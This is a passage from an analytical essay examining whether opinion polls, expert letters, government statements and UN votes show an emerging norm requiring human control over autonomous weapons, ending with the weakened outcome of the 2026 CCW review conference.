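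The experiment offers less support for the argument from dignity, on which the case for a permanent ban depends. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and by an autonomous one, yet 41 per cent thought being killed by the autonomous drone was less ethical. Many people seem to share the campaign's unease about autonomous weapons, but not its explanation based on dignity.

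The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support for using autonomous weapons was highest in China.

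Carpenter rejected Horowitz's approach in a blog post titled *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). A good reason to be wary of the approach is that conscience is supposed to restrain people when doing wrong would be useful, so telling people that a weapon is useful may only measure how readily they set conscience aside. This objection works well against a scenario in which the weapon wins battles, but less well against one in which it kills fewer civilians by mistake. Sparing civilians is a moral reason, so a person who switches to the more accurate drone may be following their conscience.

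The experiments have a different limitation: respondents choose which weapon a commander should use in one strike, but a treaty has to cover every government and every later use. A respondent could choose the autonomous drone in the Nigerian village and still want a ban because they feared what other armies would do with the technology.

### A different answer in 2026

The most recent large survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), complicates the picture. It covered 9,000 people in nine countries between January and March 2026. Ipsos did the fieldwork, but the campaign did not commission the survey. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), including a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

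That system received the lowest rating of the six in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, at 3.89. It scored 4.15 in Germany, 4.31 in the United States, 4.98 in China and 5.06 in Taiwan. An average above 4 is hard to reconcile with broad revulsion, though it does not prove that a majority approved.

The same people rated the statement that machines should *never* make decisions about life and death without human control. Average agreement ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Many respondents must have endorsed this rule and then found some merit in a weapon that appears to break it.

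The wording may explain part of this. "Defence system" sounds protective, and some people may have pictured a machine that shoots down missiles. It is also easy to agree with a general moral statement when nothing is at stake. Many people, up to 28.5 per cent in France, felt unable to judge any of the six uses, and those with strong moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to give no rating. The averages may therefore make the public look more tolerant than it is. The campaign's polls also all preceded Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and opinion may have shifted since then.

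People with moral objections rated the autonomous weapon lower, but the association between higher ratings and a general belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong. Jungherr and colleagues concluded that the public is open to military AI under certain conditions and is most uneasy when a machine kills without supervision.

The campaign's best reply is that this unease appears in surveys from 2013 to 2026, on several continents and under different wordings, and that many of those who feel it give a moral reason. People are consistently less comfortable with machines that kill on their own than with other military uses of AI, and they strongly endorse human control as a principle. But the share who reject the weapons outright depends heavily on the question asked. The polls are therefore better evidence for a rule requiring human control than for the claim that the public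 finds every autonomous weapon intolerable.

### Opinion and conscience

Even a perfect poll would measure opinion, which may not be the same as conscience. Human Rights Watch and the clinic take their definition from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who says conscience involves feeling bound by a specific moral duty. On that definition, a respondent who opposes the weapons because they might malfunction has expressed a practical worry. One who says that machines must never kill comes closer to expressing conscience, but choosing that answer from a list shows little about how deeply the person has thought or what they would give up for the principle. Like Robert Sparrow, Asaro would look for conscience mainly in public debate. He would also look for it in scholarship, art and collective action.

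The two organisations follow the jurist Theodor Meron in consulting both the public and governments. Meron thought that a range of opinions would guard against either group holding immoral views. This is sensible, but it limits what a majority can prove. The campaign would not accept 56 per cent support among Indians surveyed as proof that the weapons were moral in India, so it cannot treat 76 per cent opposition in Sweden as proof that they are immoral. Polls can still be evidence of a shared moral belief, especially when people in very different societies give the same reason.

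### Experts and companies

Human Rights Watch and the clinic expected experts to be a better guide to public conscience than polls. They cited more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, more than 160 religious leaders, and a 2015 open letter signed by more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers. In a pledge published in July 2018, more than 2,850 people and 223 organisations said that a machine should never be left to decide whether someone dies, and promised to take no part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons.

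These statements show that the concern extends well beyond disarmament groups, but they can't establish what most experts think, because an open letter lists only people who agree with it. A poll at least counts those who disagree. Some of the signatories were also part of the campaign, including two organisations behind the Nobel letter that sat on the coalition's steering committee. *Heed the Call* draws its experts mainly from technology, religion and peace work, and gives little space to military lawyers such as Michael Schmitt, who had also deliberated at length and reached a different conclusion.

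The experts' reasons varied too. The religious leaders spoke of human dignity and the sacredness of life, which is plainly the language of conscience. The 2015 letter warned mainly of an arms race. The AI company DeepMind told a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that it favoured a ban and was particularly concerned about global stability. Preventing an arms race and preserving stability may be excellent reasons for a treaty. AI researchers are well placed to say how the technology could fail or spread, but their training gives them no special authority on whether a machine should be allowed to take a life.

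Company policy has proved unstable evidence of public conscience. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google agreed to leave the project when its contract ended and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Human Rights Watch held up the promise as an example to others, but Google dropped it in February 2025. If the promise counts as evidence of public conscience, its withdrawal should too. More likely, companies set such policies in response to staff, customers and competitors, in which case neither event is strong evidence of what the public believes.

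AI companies divided over the question in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, as Human Rights Watch recounts in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the company be designated a "supply chain risk". A refusal that loses a company government business is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature on a letter, although this is evidence about only one firm. Its competitor OpenAI accepted a contract allowing "any lawful use" of its products, which lets the governments that make the law decide which autonomous weapons are off limits.

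## Whether government statements and votes amount to an emerging norm

*Heed the Call* also treats government statements as evidence of public conscience. In 2018 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic described an "emerging consensus" among states that people must keep control over the use of force. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a Human Rights Watch review of 97 countries that had spoken publicly on the subject since 2013, found that the great majority considered human control essential and that 30 wanted a ban. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch told delegates in Geneva that their draft text "provides evidence of state convergence on many important policy issues".

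Such statements are reasonable evidence of what governments think is right. To be evidence that a legal rule is forming, they would also have to show that governments mean the same thing by "human control" and keep to it because they think the law requires it.

### From human control to a ban

Only about a third of the countries in the 2020 survey wanted a ban, so the claim of a consensus depends on Docherty's inference that requiring human control amounts to banning weapons without it. The inference is logically sound, just as a law requiring every car to have working brakes also bans cars without them. But it supports a consensus only if governments agree on what counts as human control, and several accept some form of human control while rejecting the ban that is supposed to follow from it.

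Britain has long said that its weapons will always be under human control, but it has opposed a ban for almost as long. Under a US defence directive, people must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when their weapons use force. The US delegation said in Geneva in 2018 that judgment over the use of force is not the same as control over the weapon, and that the appropriate level varies with the circumstances. Russia has also called human control important, but in its working papers it leaves the form of that control to each state.

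In April 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and the campaign added it to the list of states in favour of a ban. That same month China submitted a paper that defined these weapons so narrowly that hardly any army would want one. Among other things, a weapon had to be impossible to switch off once it had started. Under this definition, China could support the ban and still build almost any autonomous weapon.

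Human Rights Watch's own January 2026 statement also weakens the inference. The draft text contained duties to preserve human judgment and control, but Human Rights Watch complained that it "does not make clear that a lack of such control warrants a prohibition", and asked for an explicit one. The duty and the ban differ in practice because a government that has promised only "context-appropriate" control can say that the context called for very little.

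### What the counts measure

The campaign and its researchers have published many counts of governments. The figures range from 26 to 163, mainly because a state has to do much more to be included in some counts than in others.

| Count | Date | What a state did to be included |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2018 | Called for a ban |
| More than 100 | 2018 | Called for a legally binding instrument, or belonged to a bloc that did |
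| Nearly all speakers | 2018 | Endorsed some form of human control |
| 76 | September 2026 | Accepted the Geneva draft as a basis for negotiations |
| 98 | November 2026 | Supported a binding instrument by the middle of the review conference |
| 130 | 2026 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point |
| 163 | 2026 | Voted for a General Assembly resolution |

The closest comparison in the table is between the "more than 100" states of 2018 and the 130 of 2026, which suggests a modest increase. The table does not show growth from 26 to 163, because the 26 states wanted to outlaw the weapons, whereas a "legally binding instrument" may ban them, restrict them or only codify existing law.

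Even that comparison is unreliable, because the 2018 figure included the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, because of its joint statements. A government may let a joint statement pass without caring much about it, or even while disagreeing with it. India belongs to the movement, but it has said that a binding instrument would be premature, and in 2023 it voted against the first General Assembly resolution on the subject.

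The figure of 130 comes from Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that it includes every state that has expressed "general support" since the monitoring began. That is about two-thirds of the world's states, but a government that endorsed the idea once, years ago, counts as much as one that argues for it at every meeting. The same article reports that 76 states would negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a binding instrument, so not all of them are among the 130.

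Automated Decision Research also examined the positions of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert meeting of March 2026. Of these, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. Support is therefore weaker among the governments most engaged in the talks than among governments in general.

The most informative figure is probably the 98 in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, because it concerns a single meeting at which a decision was due. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), gives a similar number, around 100. Many states do not belong to the CCW and others may not have spoken, so the gap between 98 and 130 need not mean that any state changed its position.

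### Four years of votes at the General Assembly

Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly every year since 2023. States vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
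|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Six states, including Russia and the United States |

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states voted for the resolution in 2026. Support has therefore been very high from the start and roughly level since.

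Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) presented the first vote as a sign of "widespread desire from states to make progress towards new international law". Yet the 2023 resolution mainly stressed that the weapons raised urgent concerns and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution arranged consultations. In 2025 the Assembly mentioned "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" and called on the CCW states to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The 2025 resolution did not declare any weapon unlawful or require states to keep control of one. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not launch treaty negotiations.

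A yes vote commits a government to little, as the American record shows. The United States opposed a treaty throughout, but it voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against the one in 2025. Anyone who had counted it as a supporter of a new norm in 2024 would have had to remove it a year later.

It also matters which states abstained. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists 15 states that abstained in 2024. They include China, India, Israel and Türkiye, which all have large drone or missile programmes, and Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which fear Russia more than most countries do.

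### The test for custom

In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted 16 conclusions on how to identify customary law. The conclusions keep the two established elements, a general practice and its acceptance as law, and add detail that is directly relevant to the campaign's evidence.

The Commission's position partly helps the campaign, because it accepts that practice includes what states say as well as what they do. Statements in Geneva can therefore count. But practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and a state's practice may deserve less weight if it is inconsistent. For example, a government might praise human control in a speech but buy weapons that need less of it.

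Acceptance as law is harder to show. A state that calls for negotiating a rule on human control is expressing a wish for a future law, not a belief that the law already exists. Almost all of the campaign's counts measure that wish. Better evidence would be a military manual that forbids attacks without human control *because* they are illegal, or protests that another state broke the law simply by using an autonomous weapon.

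Under the conclusions, the conduct of non-governmental organisations does not create custom, although it may be relevant when lawyers assess the practice of states. The Commission's commentary gives such groups an indirect role in prompting states to act and recording what they do. The campaign's polls and open letters therefore cannot count towards a customary rule, but its lists of country positions can help lawyers find state practice that does.

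On General Assembly resolutions, the Commission followed the International Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court said that a resolution, though not binding, can be evidence that states accept a rule as law, depending on its content and the conditions of its adoption. A series of resolutions may show that acceptance developing over time. The Assembly had been condemning the use of nuclear weapons since 1961, but often with substantial numbers of states voting against or abstaining. The court found that these resolutions did not prove *opinio juris*, or acceptance of the rule as law. It saw a "nascent" legal belief, but found that the nuclear powers' continuing reliance on deterrence kept that belief from becoming a rule.

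The resolutions on autonomous weapons have had much stronger support than the 1961 resolution on nuclear weapons, since no more than six states have opposed any of those adopted from 2023 to 2025. But their content is much weaker evidence of a norm. The 1961 resolution declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter, which is a statement about existing law. A resolution that asks for reports, consultations and a finished draft contains very little that a court could treat as a rule, even when 164 states vote for it.

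### Whose practice counts

In a 1969 judgment on the continental shelf, the International Court of Justice said that the state practice behind a customary rule should include that of states whose interests are "specially affected". For autonomous weapons, these presumably include the United States, Russia, China and Israel, which build them. A rule based on the practice of states without such weapons would have weak support, because a state's not using a weapon it has never owned is little evidence that it feels legally bound not to.

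A country whose people are likely to be attacked with these weapons has at least as much at stake as one whose companies sell them, and many of the states calling for a treaty could plausibly describe themselves that way. The Commission's commentary refers to states particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with a rule, and potential victims fit the second description. Their support for a treaty does not cancel the opposition of the military powers, but it is still legally relevant.

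Even if a customary rule formed, it might not bind the countries the campaign most wants to constrain. Under the Commission's conclusions, a state is not bound by a rule if it clearly objects while the rule is forming and keeps objecting afterward. Russia and the United States have publicly objected to new prohibitions for years. This makes custom less useful as a way around a veto.

### The practice that may be setting a different norm

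In a 2018 article in the *Review of International Studies* and the book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armed forces create norms by designing, testing and using weapons. They therefore think that diplomatic speeches are not the main place to look for a norm. By "norm" they mean a shared standard of what is appropriate, which can take hold without public debate and without becoming law.

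Bode and Huelss's clearest case is air defence. For decades armies and navies have used systems that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles or aircraft faster than a person could. A human operator is still present but has only seconds to decide and relies on the computer to identify the target. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Governments investigated the accidents and kept the systems. Bode and Huelss argue that each decision like this makes it a little more normal for human control to mean supervising a process that the person cannot really check.

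This argument is a serious problem for the campaign because it suggests that states could unanimously endorse human control while the control people actually exercise declines. But shooting at a missile is very different from hunting for people, and tolerance of the first does not show that anyone accepts the second. A common military practice, like a speech, also does not create a legal rule by itself; states must believe that the law permits or requires the practice. Still, the argument undermines any assumption that the norm the campaign wants will strengthen over time.

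### Can a norm grow before it binds?

The campaign's best answer to the legal objections is that norms rarely begin as law. In the standard account, published by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink in 1998, campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt a norm. Once enough have done so, others follow quickly, partly to protect their reputations, and eventually most people take the norm for granted. A norm at the first stage will fail every test for customary law, so failing those tests doesn't show that no norm is emerging.

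Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that the tipping point seldom comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. If support for a binding instrument counts as adoption, the campaign passed that mark long ago. But they added that it matters which states have adopted the norm, and called a state "critical" if the norm's purpose would fail without it. For landmines, the critical states were those that made the mines or had many of them in the ground, and by 1997 several of these, including Britain and France, had come to support a ban. Most of the comparable states for autonomous weapons oppose a binding instrument.

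The landmine norm also shows that progress can reverse. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they felt threatened by Russia. All but Finland had abstained on autonomous weapons a few months earlier. A government's support for limits on a weapon matters most when it would like to use that weapon, and few of the states on the campaign's lists have yet faced that choice.

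### What happened in 2026

US policy moved in the opposite direction at the start of the year. In a memorandum of 9 January on AI strategy, Hegseth told the defence department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo did not order the department to remove people from decisions to strike. But if contracts forbid only what the law forbids, and the United States thinks that no law specifically requires human control, then that control depends on a policy the department can change. Stanciuc reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

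In Geneva, an expert group under a Dutch chair was finishing three years of work on a draft. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the version the group was considering at the start of September listed what human control and judgment involved, including limits on the type of target and on the time and area of an operation, assurances that only a human could change the target or mission, and the ability to switch the system off. Docherty urged states to adopt that text or a stronger one and warned that "anything less would undo the progress".

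Nearly 130 countries agreed on a weaker text on 5 September, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the text heavily watered down and blamed those two countries. The 76 states that had supported the draft as a basis for negotiations had accepted earlier versions, so their support does not automatically extend to the weaker one.

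The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes what followed. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and under a new sentence the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. On Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone from the text.

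States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may be binding or optional, and experts are to report back in 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the agreement "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing.

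### The opponents' reasons

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards (2026) quotes at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, that existing humanitarian law already applies, that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It preferred a non-binding text because states could adopt and update one more quickly, but it also asked for five more years to write the text, which makes this reason less persuasive.

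The paper also appealed to "State practice in using autonomy in weapon systems", which it said could reduce the risk to civilians. State practice is one of the two elements of customary international law, and a leading military power was citing its own side's use of autonomy as a reason against new prohibitions, which is close to what Bode and Huelss predicted.

Russia has made a similar case in its working papers in Geneva over the years, arguing that existing law is sufficient, that states don't agree on how to define the weapons, and that automated systems can spare civilians by aiming more accurately than people. In November its head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, though this may have been a tactic. Israel has likewise argued that the technology could help armies obey the law. India objected in 2023 partly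 because it feared that the General Assembly would duplicate the work of the CCW.

In 2019 these governments joined the other CCW states in adopting a principle that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The principle requires much less than the campaign wants, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having controlled it in any detail.

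### What a veto proves

Russia's refusal does not show that most governments reject a norm of human control. The roughly 100 states that asked for binding negotiations would probably have got them under majority voting. Edwards reports the campaign's estimate that only about a dozen states oppose a treaty.

The majority also does not show that a rule already exists. The opponents include some of the states whose practice matters most, and in November they resisted the substance of a rule as well as the procedure for making one. Stanciuc reports that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules, that France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and that treaty supporters such as Austria, Brazil and Ireland weakened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

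That last decision was understandable, but it leaves open how much those supporters would give up for the norm. If 98 states negotiated a treaty outside the CCW, as Human Rights Watch has urged, and then turned down weapons their own armies wanted, they would show the practice and sense of obligation that their speeches and votes so far have not.
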